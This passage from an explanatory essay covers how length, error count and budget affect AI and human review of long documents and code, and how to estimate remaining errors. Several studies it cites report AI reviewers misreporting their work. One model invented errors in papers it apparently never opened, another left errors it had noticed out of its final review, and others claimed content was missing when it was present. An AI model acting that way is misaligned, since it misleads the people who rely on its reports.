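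None of these papers had more than 20 pages, so the results don't show how well the same models would check an 80-page report.

### Longer inputs and later positions

Earlier studies of code mostly found that length and position affect AI reviewers too. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) placed security flaws at different points in files of different sizes. Models found fewer flaws in larger files and fewer towards the end of a file, and position had the stronger effect. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) likewise found that models were best at locating faults in the first quarter of a program and worst in the last.

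*SoK* (2025) found that detection within single functions was better in longer ones and that the flaw's position made no significant difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because its longest group of functions started at 90 lines. A model may understand code better with a few dozen extra lines but be distracted by thousands.

*Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) reported that error detection in documents dropped significantly beyond 5,000 characters, but it tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested similarly old models on financial documents. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of reported errors that are real, fell from 40% to 17% as the documents grew from 2,500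 to 50,200 words.

That drop doesn't prove that models miss more errors in long documents. The main set of documents had about one error per 1,100 words, while the separate set of very long ones had one per 20,700. Suppose a model catches 2 of 4 errors in 2,500 words and raises 2 false alarms. Its F1 score is 50%. If it still catches 2 of 4 errors in 50,000 words and raises false alarms at the same rate per word, it raises 40 and its score falls to 9%.

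*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors planted in 60 academic papers, three in each. The model caught 3 of 6 errors when it received one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in small batches and 4 of 144 in large ones. For the large batches, it returned neat tables of invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers.

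Batch size is an unlikely explanation, because the large batches had eight papers each and the model caught 15 of 21 errors in a small batch of seven. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address and may have failed to open many of them, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can report errors in documents it hasn't read. A simple program can catch this by searching the document for each passage the model presents as a quotation.

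*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on newer models. One of the systems it compares, OpenAIReview, reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. The study compares OpenAIReview with a single prompt that asks the same model to review the whole paper.

| Model | Whole paper in one prompt | Passage by passage |
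|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |

This suggests that models don't give every passage of a long input the attention they could, although the two methods also differ in their instructions and amount of computation. Nobody seems to have measured how error detection by current leading models changes when only the length varies. *AgentProcessBench* found AI judges less accurate in the longest agent runs, which also suggests that length still matters.

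### More errors in the same input

A model might also be more likely to miss an error when there are more to find, as people are in some visual searches. Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether this happens, because every altered paper contained four errors. A model's chance of catching one of them did not depend measurably on how severe the other three were, so blatant errors did not seem to distract from subtle ones.

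*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that success rates in complex projects fell to single digits when a file had three or more faulty lines. If success means naming every faulty line, as the paper's findings suggest, much of this drop is expected. A model with an independent 50% chance of finding each line will find all three only 12.5% of the time. Even one or two of the three lines would give a reviewer a useful lead.

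### When an AI reviewer stops early

AI reviewers don't tire, but they can stop before finding every error. When Nguyen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash review whole conference papers in one prompt, it made an average of 3.7 comments per paper, compared with about 13 when it reviewed them passage by passage. If a model returns roughly the same number of comments whatever the length, the share of errors it reports falls as the output grows. A prompt that asks for "the five most important problems" has the same effect.

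Models also leave errors they have noticed out of their reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best reviewer caught 27% of the errors, and it recorded some of the others in its working log but not in its final review. A team could ask for the complete list of suspected errors as well as the finished review.

Lijo's experiment shows how instructions can make an AI reviewer check too little. Each brief contained nine figures, and the prompt specified that a lookup took 3 minutes and an escaped error lost 600 minutes. Looking up all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile at a 30% error rate, where it prevents an expected loss of up to 180 minutes, but not at 3%, where it prevents at most 18.

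When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, 30%, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and a wrong figure got through in 9 of the 40 briefs (22.5%). The reviewer still corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came from making fewer lookups, which was a sensible response to the false rate.

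Telling the reviewer to treat the drafter's track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. It is probably better to leave the track record out of the prompt and require a check of every item. The experiment tested one AI model on one-page briefs, so it doesn't show that human reviewers would react the same way.

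### How false alarms use up the budget

Every report from an AI reviewer takes time to judge, whether or not it is right. In the financial benchmark, GPT-4o caught a larger share of errors than human reviewers in all three categories, but only 28% to 43% of its reports were right, compared with 83% to 85% of the humans' reports. Users of OpenAIReview complained mostly about false alarms and trivial comments, although they liked more comments than they disliked.

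Newer models seem to do better. For most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the reports on clean copies were clearly false. Reports of mathematical errors were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures exclude ambiguous reports, which can take the longest to judge.

A human reviewer who covers 300 lines an hour in code with 10 errors per 1,000 lines finds about three errors in the first hour. If judging each of the AI reviewer's reports takes three minutes, the human can judge 20 in an hour, and will find errors faster this way than by reading if more than 15% of the reports are real. As reading turns up fewer errors per hour, this threshold falls. The comparison ignores how much harm the errors do, so checking a list of real but trivial errors may still be a poor use of the hour.

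The number of reports also grows with length. The next table assumes that the AI reviewer catches 60% of the errors and that half of its reports are right.

| Lines | Errors present | Reports to judge | Time needed at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 24 | 1.2 hours |
| 5,000 | 50 | 60 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 100 | 120 | 6 hours |

A human reviewer can judge 80 of the AI reviewer's reports in four hours, and about 40 of those will be real errors. The same person would find at most 12 errors in that time by reading alone, however long the change is. The AI reviewer therefore raises the limit on how many errors can be found, but the human's time still limits the number. If the agent acts on every report without anyone judging them, that limit disappears, but the agent will also change passages that were right.

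### AI and human reviews of Nature-family papers

The share of reports that are correct depends on the comparison. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, rated its significance from 0 to 2.

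| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. The difference in significance may be partly because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8. People limited to five would probably leave out their minor points too. The study rated only the criticisms reviewers made, so it can't show what share of a paper's errors each reviewer missed.

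The scientists' most common complaint was that AI reviewers didn't know what is normal in a field. One AI reviewer, for example, criticized a particle physics paper for not releasing material that researchers at CERN usually keep internal. In 37 of 260 comments about weaknesses, the AI reviewer had claimed that something was missing when the paper contained it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model summarizing earlier material when it runs out of room for the full text. If they are right, longer outputs will also cause more of these false alarms.

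The AI reviewers were good at tedious work. They checked statistical assumptions and read the authors' code, which one scientist admitted not doing regularly because it takes too long.

### Whether people read less carefully afterwards

A person who knows that an AI has already checked the output may spend less time on it. How much this matters depends on how good the AI reviewer is. Suppose it catches 27% of the 20 errors in the 2,000-line change, leaving about 15, and judging its reports takes no time. A person who then reads for the full four hours misses 8 errors, compared with 11 without the AI reviewer. If the person reads for less than about 1.9 hours, more errors escape than in a four-hour read without the AI reviewer.

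An AI reviewer that catches 60% of the errors leaves only 8, even if nobody reads the change. But some kinds of error would then get through almost every time, such as the omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test. The remaining errors are also probably harder to spot, and because they are rarer, people may miss a larger share of them (the low-prevalence effect).

The largest trial so far gives only indirect evidence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers. In a voluntary survey, participants rated AI reviews higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but said the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues. Among those involved in judging the papers, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and 55.6% said it hadn't. Most therefore didn't simply adopt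 the AI's view, but they may have read the papers less carefully, which the survey didn't measure.

### Chunks or the whole document

Nguyen and colleagues' results favour reviewing a long document in passages, as long as the model keeps track of the rest. Another system in their comparison, 'coarse', gave sections to separate agents in parallel and then filtered their comments. On all four models they tested with both methods, it caught fewer errors than a single prompt. The filtering may be the cause, but separate agents can also miss connections between sections.

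For each passage, the model should also get the original request, the definitions the passage depends on and any related passages. But more context isn't always better. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) found that too much surrounding code sometimes led models to change the wrong file. A second pass can then compare only the figures, units and definitions collected from all the passages, which together are much shorter than the full output.

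### One model or several

Adding a different model helps more than running the same one again. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, 20 more than the best one alone, while rerunning a model found nothing new. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together caught 83.3% of errors, compared with 71.6% for the best one alone. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 alone would have caught 91% if they had missed errors independently, so the models miss many of the same errors. Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

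Each additional model also adds comments to judge. The 11 system configurations in Litvak's results made about 3,640 comments on the ten papers, or 364 per paper. GPT-5.5 made 51 per paper in its best configuration. Many of the 364 will be duplicates, but judging them all at a minute each would still take about six hours, compared with 51 minutes for GPT-5.5's comments. For most teams, two good models from different companies are probably a sensible start, with a program or a third model to merge duplicate comments.

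Some people have a model review its own work in a new session, where it doesn't see the conversation that produced the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

| Review | Planted errors caught | Reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% |
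| Same session, twice | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New session, with the original prompt | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New session, with only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that reviewing in a new session beat all the alternatives. Song later excluded one run whose records couldn't be verified, and the combined F1 score then showed a clear advantage only over reviewing twice in the same session. Starting a new session is still a reasonable default because it requires almost nothing extra, but these data don't show that it beats a single review in the original session.

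The same model caught 59 of Litvak's 100 errors, about twice the share it caught here. This is probably because the two studies used different errors and matched reports to them differently, so a published catch rate is a poor predictor of the rate a team will get on its own work.

### AI first or human first

Nobody seems to have directly compared having the AI reviewer go first with having a person go first. If the AI reviewer goes first, the agent can fix the obvious errors before a person spends any time on them, but the person may then rely on the AI reviewer's list and look mainly where it points. If the person goes first, they form their own view, but they use part of the budget to find errors that the AI reviewer would have caught using almost none of it.

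A compromise is to run the AI reviewer first and have the agent fix the errors that a program can confirm, such as totals that don't add up. The person then reads the most important part before seeing the remaining reports. With four hours for the 2,000-line change, they might read the 400 most important lines in two hours, judge 20 reports in the third hour and use the fourth for the unread lines. They should also look for missing content, which AI reviewers are weak at finding.

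### Measuring the gain with planted errors

A team can test an AI reviewer on its own past outputs, after auditing them and correcting the errors it finds.

1. Plant errors of the kinds the agent actually makes, and delete some necessary passages as well. To isolate the effect of length, put the same error in a five-page excerpt and in the complete 40-page report. Vary its position in the report too.

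2. Ask for errors, not for a general review, and don't tell the model how many there are. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) shows why. When GPT-5.4 knew the number, its score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for matching the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

3. Count an error as caught only if the model identifies the right place and the right problem. *FLAWS* (2025) also limits the number and length of the passages a model can report, so that it can't score well by flagging everything. For long outputs, the limit should grow with length.

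4. Run the AI reviewer on copies without planted errors, and have a person judge its reports. Some of them may be real errors that the audit missed. Record how long the judging takes.

5. Randomly assign people to review with or without the AI reviewer, and give both groups the same total time, including the time for judging reports. Compare the share of planted errors that each group catches.

The last step is to measure how much the AI reviewer improves people's error detection. If people catch 45% of the errors alone and 65% with an AI reviewer that catches 60% by itself, the gain is 20 percentage points. If they catch only 60% with it, they add nothing to what the AI reviewer finds, perhaps because they spend all their time checking the passages it flags.

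Tests with planted errors may still overstate how well AI reviewers find real ones. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which no model caught more than 21.1% of the errors that had led to corrections or retractions in 83 published papers. Models have improved since then, but a team should also check how many of the errors found in its own full audits the AI reviewer would have caught.

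## Estimating what remains and deciding whether to accept

Suppose two people review the 2,000-line change from the opening example and together find 16 errors. After the agent fixes them, someone has to decide whether to accept the change. Knowing that the reviewers found 16 errors doesn't help much, because the change could have contained 17 or 40. The team can estimate how many remain from how much the two reviewers' lists overlap, from the share of deliberately planted errors they caught, or from how quickly they stopped finding new ones. Each method can be badly wrong, most often by underestimating the number of errors left.

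### Errors that both reviewers found

Let the first reviewer find *n1* errors and the second *n2*, with *m* errors on both lists, and let *N* be the unknown total. If the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error that the first one found as any other error, they catch the same share of the first reviewer's list as of all the errors:

m / n1 = n2 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m

For example, the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 6 of the first one's 12, so they presumably caught half of all the errors. Since they found 10, there should be 20 errors in total. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 distinct errors, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither reviewer found. The method is called *capture-recapture*, after biologists who mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

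The same result follows from a shorter formula:

errors left = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

This gives an estimate of 6 × 4 / 6 = 4 errors left. The estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the two reviewers had both found 5 of the same errors instead of 6, it would be 7, and if they had both found 7, it would be about 2.

When the lists have no errors in common, the formula divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman adds 1 to the number found by both, which gives 3.4 in the example and always produces an answer. That answer isn't always useful. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account of AI-assisted work, applied the correction to two reviews that had found 0 and 12 errors and got a total of 12, which implies that no errors remained. But a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence about how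 many errors the other one missed.

Under a fixed budget, the estimate also gets worse as the artifact gets longer. Suppose two reviewers have two hours each and cover 300 lines an hour, in code with 10 errors per 1,000 lines. Under the exponential detection law, the expected number of errors that both reviewers find is 2.0 in a 1,000-line change, 1.3 in a 2,000-line change and 0.8 in a 4,000-line change. This overlap shrinks because each reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors in a longer change, even though there are more errors to find. The reviewers who found 12 and 10 errors would have needed about 11 hours in total. A team with only four hours should pool the lists from several similar changes before using the formula.

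### Unequal difficulty and divided reading

The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If some are harder for both reviewers, it underestimates how many remain, because the overlap comes mostly from the easy ones. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors are easy, so each reviewer catches 90% of them, and the other 10 are hard, so each catches 20%. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and 8.5 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.5, or 14.2. Together the reviewers have found 13.5 distinct errors, so the estimated number remaining is less than one, while the true number is 6.5.

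Two runs of the same AI reviewer are likely to have this problem. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that, within the same type of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped a median of 6.3 times more with each other than with the bugs the software's maintainers had fixed.

Dividing the document between reviewers has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If one reads the first half and finds 6 errors while the other reads the second half and finds 5, they can't find any of the same ones. Chapman's version then gives 30 errors left, however many there really are. The estimate is also too high when both read everything but concentrate on different halves. If each catches 80% of the errors in their favourite half and 20% in the other, they miss about 3 of 20 errors, but the original formula gives about 14.

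The method therefore conflicts with giving reviewers different roles or chapters. As a compromise, both reviewers can read the same fifth of the artifact independently and divide the rest. The overlap between the errors they find in the shared fifth gives an estimate of the share of errors each reviewer catches, which the team can apply to the parts that only one person read. A fifth of one change contains too few errors for this estimate, so the team has to pool the results of many reviews.

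In either arrangement, the reviewers should finish their lists before they talk to each other. Someone then has to remove false alarms and decide which entries describe the same error. The estimate will be too high if false alarms reported by only one reviewer are left in, or if one error is counted as two because the reviewers described it differently.

### How often the estimate leads to the right decision

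A team can decide whether to order a second review without knowing the exact number of remaining errors. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give an example in which inspectors find 20 of 30 defects but estimate a total of only 24. They believe they found 83% of the defects when they found 67%. If the team's rule is to inspect again when it has found less than 57%, it still correctly decides not to, because both figures are above the threshold.

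To see how often this works, El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. They ran 1,000 inspections in each of 48 conditions, which varied in the number of hard defects, how hard those defects were and how capable the two inspectors were. A second review counted as the right decision when the inspectors had found less than 57% of the defects, the average for code inspections in an earlier literature review. They repeated the analysis with a stricter threshold of 70%. They compared six estimators and recommend Chapman's, mainly because the others often gave no estimate or an extreme one.

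Four of the conditions show how widely the results for Chapman's estimator vary:

| Defects and inspectors | Share of defects found | Right decision, 57% bar | Right decision, 70% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy, two strong inspectors | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All easy, two average inspectors | 70% | 82% | 50% |
| All moderately hard, two average inspectors | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 10 easy and 20 very hard, two strong inspectors | 41% | 2% | 6% |

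In the last row, the inspectors found about 12 of the 30 defects, but the typical estimate of the total was 14. They would nearly always have passed a document that still contained 18 defects.

The estimate led to the right decision at least 70% of the time in only 8 of the 48 conditions with the lower bar and 16 with the higher one. El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommend it because it usually beats the common practice of never inspecting twice. But by the study's figures for the lower bar, always inspecting twice would have been right in about 76% of the simulated inspections, compared with 47% for the estimate and 24% for never doing so.

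This comparison favours second reviews because most of the simulated teams did poorly, and it leaves out the effort a second review takes. It still suggests that a low estimate from two reviewers is weak grounds for acceptance. El-Emam and Laitenberger call the results "not fully satisfying", and an earlier study with data from a real experiment concluded that such estimates weren't usable with two inspectors. A high estimate from reviewers who read the same text is more informative, since differences in how hard errors are to find usually lower the estimate.

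More reviewers make other methods possible, such as fitting a curve to the results. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* tested a procedure for choosing between curve fitting and capture-recapture, and found it about as accurate as either method alone.

### Planted errors

Planting errors lets a team estimate how many real errors remain with a single reviewer. Suppose the team plants 10 errors in a report, and the reviewer catches 6 of them along with 9 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the reviewer also caught 60% of the real errors. The report then had 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, and 6 remain. With so few planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would leave between 1 and 25 real errors.

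*To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in AI papers, and an AI checker caught 60% of them. In a separate set of 60 papers, people confirmed 263 of the mistakes the checker reported. At the same detection rate, those papers would contain about 438 mistakes, 175 of them unreported. But the checker caught 67% of the planted mistakes in formulas and only 54% of those in cross-references. If its detection rate for real mistakes is between those two, about 130 to 225 mistakes went unreported.

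The choice of planted errors can matter far more than that. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025) describes a test in which a language model checked information that people had copied from research papers into a table. The model caught 1 of 10 wrong publication dates, 1 of 4 irrelevant passages, and none of the errors made by swapping two columns or rows. If it had also found 5 real errors, the estimated total of real errors would be 50 based on the planted dates and 20 based on the planted passages. The swaps would give no estimate, because the model caught none of them.

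A team should plant realistic errors and calculate the share caught separately for each type. If the share varies greatly between types, a single overall estimate isn't very useful. The team also has to list the errors it plants and remove any the reviewer misses. The safest method is to plant them in a copy and transfer only the corrections of real errors to the original.

### The falling number of finds per hour

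The third method uses the times at which a reviewer found each error. Under the exponential law, every hour spent on the whole artifact catches the same share of the errors that remain. If a reviewer finds 6 errors in the first two hours and 4 in the next two, the number of finds has fallen by a third. Further two-hour periods should yield 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 and so on, which add up to 8. In general, with *r1* finds in the first period and *r2* in an equally long second one,

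errors left = r2² / (r1 − r2)

| Found in hours 1–2 | Found in hours 3–4 | Estimated errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | No finite estimate |

All three reviewers found 10 errors in four hours, so finding one or two errors a little earlier or later changes the estimate completely. As with the other methods, a team needs to pool many reviews.

A more basic problem is that the formula makes sense only if the reviewer goes over the whole artifact in each period. A reviewer who reads from start to finish sees new pages every hour, so finding fewer errors may only mean that the later pages are better. Even if they do cover everything each time, they will find fewer errors as they get tired, and the estimate will be too low. A drop in both pages read per hour and errors found is a warning sign.

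Curves fitted to the early finds also tend to miss the hard errors, which turn up slowly. Paina and colleagues counted 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects at the start of 2025 and were fixed in the next 18 months. A long-tailed curve fitted the rate of fixes better than an exponential one. They estimate that the number of fixed bugs dating from the start of 2025 or earlier will reach 5,200 to 5,900 after five years and 7,200 to 9,400 after ten. *More testers* found a similar tail among human testers. After 40 students had each tested a program for two hours, one more student would still have found an average of 0.3 new defects.

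### Ten hours for one person or one hour for ten people

A team that wants two lists has to divide its hours between two people, and this could reduce the number of errors they find. Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl (2012), in *How many individuals to use in a QA task with fixed total effort?*, treat the division as an optimization problem with two variables, the number of people and the time each one gets. If one person catches a given error with probability *p(t)* in *t* hours, and *k* people share *T* hours and work independently, then

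chance that someone catches the error = 1 − (1 − p(T/k))^k

The best *k* depends on how *p* grows with time. The table uses a total of ten hours and three illustrative curves. The first two are the steady and slow-start curves from earlier. On the third, each person has a 40% chance of never recognizing the error and otherwise takes 5 hours on average to find it.

| One person's chance of detection | 1 person, 10 hours | 2 people, 5 hours each | 5 people, 2 hours each | 10 people, 1 hour each |
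|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Slow start | 63% | 39% | 18% | 10% |
| May never recognize it | 52% | 61% | 67% | 68% |

Ten people with an hour each would do well on errors that one person might never recognize, but very badly on errors that take hours of study. Mäntylä and colleagues likewise concluded that the best number of people depends on the size of the budget and on how the chance of finding each defect grows with time. They used what people had found partway through longer reviews, and nobody in their data had worked against a deadline.

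*More testers*, the follow-up experiment, did impose a deadline. As described earlier, five students with two hours each did much better than one with 9.9 hours. Two students with two hours each also found slightly more defects than the single student (12.1 on average against 11.3), in less than half the total time. Results varied less for groups of five. The middle 90% ran from 15 to 24 defects for these groups and from 4 to 18 for single testers, so a larger group partly protects against one weak tester.

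Someone has to merge the groups' reports, though. Five students made about 38 valid reports for their 19 distinct defects, so about half were duplicates. The comparison also wasn't randomized. The two conditions ran in different years, and the students without a deadline worked unsupervised and reported their own hours.

*More testers* cites an earlier inspection study by Biffl and Halling in which dividing the same total reading time among several people made almost no difference. One person reading for four hours caught 18% of the defects, and two people reading for two hours each caught 16%. With six hours in total, one person caught 21% and three people caught 22.5%. These inspectors had no deadline either, and might have read differently if they had known they would have to stop after two hours.

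Two people are probably a good choice for reviewing a long AI-written change. They lose little if detection is steady, notice some different errors, and can compare their lists. Ten people with an hour each would spend much of that time working out what the change does. For AI reviewers, using different models seems to help only slightly. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), one pass by each of four models found an expected 68 of 95 known security flaws, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model.

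### Accept, review again, shorten or reject

An estimate of how many errors remain is useful only together with an estimate of the harm they would do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They suggest that teams that can test software on real users first should divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. With 100 reports and 4 defects reported once, about 4% of the problems users encounter should be ones nobody has reported yet.

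Their upper bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the true risk was within the bound in 53% of samples of 25 reports and in 89% of samples of 100. The bound also doesn't measure how serious the unseen problems are.

For most reviews, a rough average cost per escaped error has to do. The cost of accepting is then

errors left × extra cost of an escaped error compared with repairing it now

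As in Lijo's rule, another review is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs. The team should also consider the costs of shortening the artifact and of doing without it.

Take the 2,000-line change in which two reviewers found 16 errors and estimated that 4 remain. Since such estimates tend to be too low, the team also plans for 8. Suppose each escaped error costs 6 extra hours of work, and the team has these options:

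- **Accept.** All the remaining errors escape.
- **Review again.** A third person spends four hours and catches 30% of the remaining errors. Under the exponential law it would be 45%, but the errors that two people missed are probably harder than average.
- **Shorten.** The agent removes half of the code, and half of the remaining errors with it. One new error slips in and escapes, checking the result takes three hours, and the lost features were worth 6 hours.
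- **Reject.** The team loses the whole benefit of the change, 40 hours of saved work.

| Option | Cost if 4 errors remain | Cost if 8 errors remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Review again | 21 hours | 38 hours |
| Shorten | 27 hours | 39 hours |
| Reject | 40 hours | 40 hours |

Another review comes to the fewest hours in both columns, so the team doesn't need to know which estimate is right. But with 8 errors left, three options are within two hours of each other, so a small change in the assumptions would reorder them.

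The time lost to each escaped error matters more. At 1 hour per error, accepting takes the least time in both columns, with totals of 4 and 8 hours. At 20 hours per error, another review brings the total to 60 or 116 hours, and rejecting the change takes the least time. A team that doesn't know whether an escaped error would take up one hour or twenty should find out before refining its estimate of how many errors remain.

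If the budget is fixed and nobody has another four hours, the option in the second row is unavailable. The team should then accept the change if it believes 4 errors remain. If it believes 8 remain, it should ask for a shorter version if someone can spare the three hours to check it, and otherwise reject the change.
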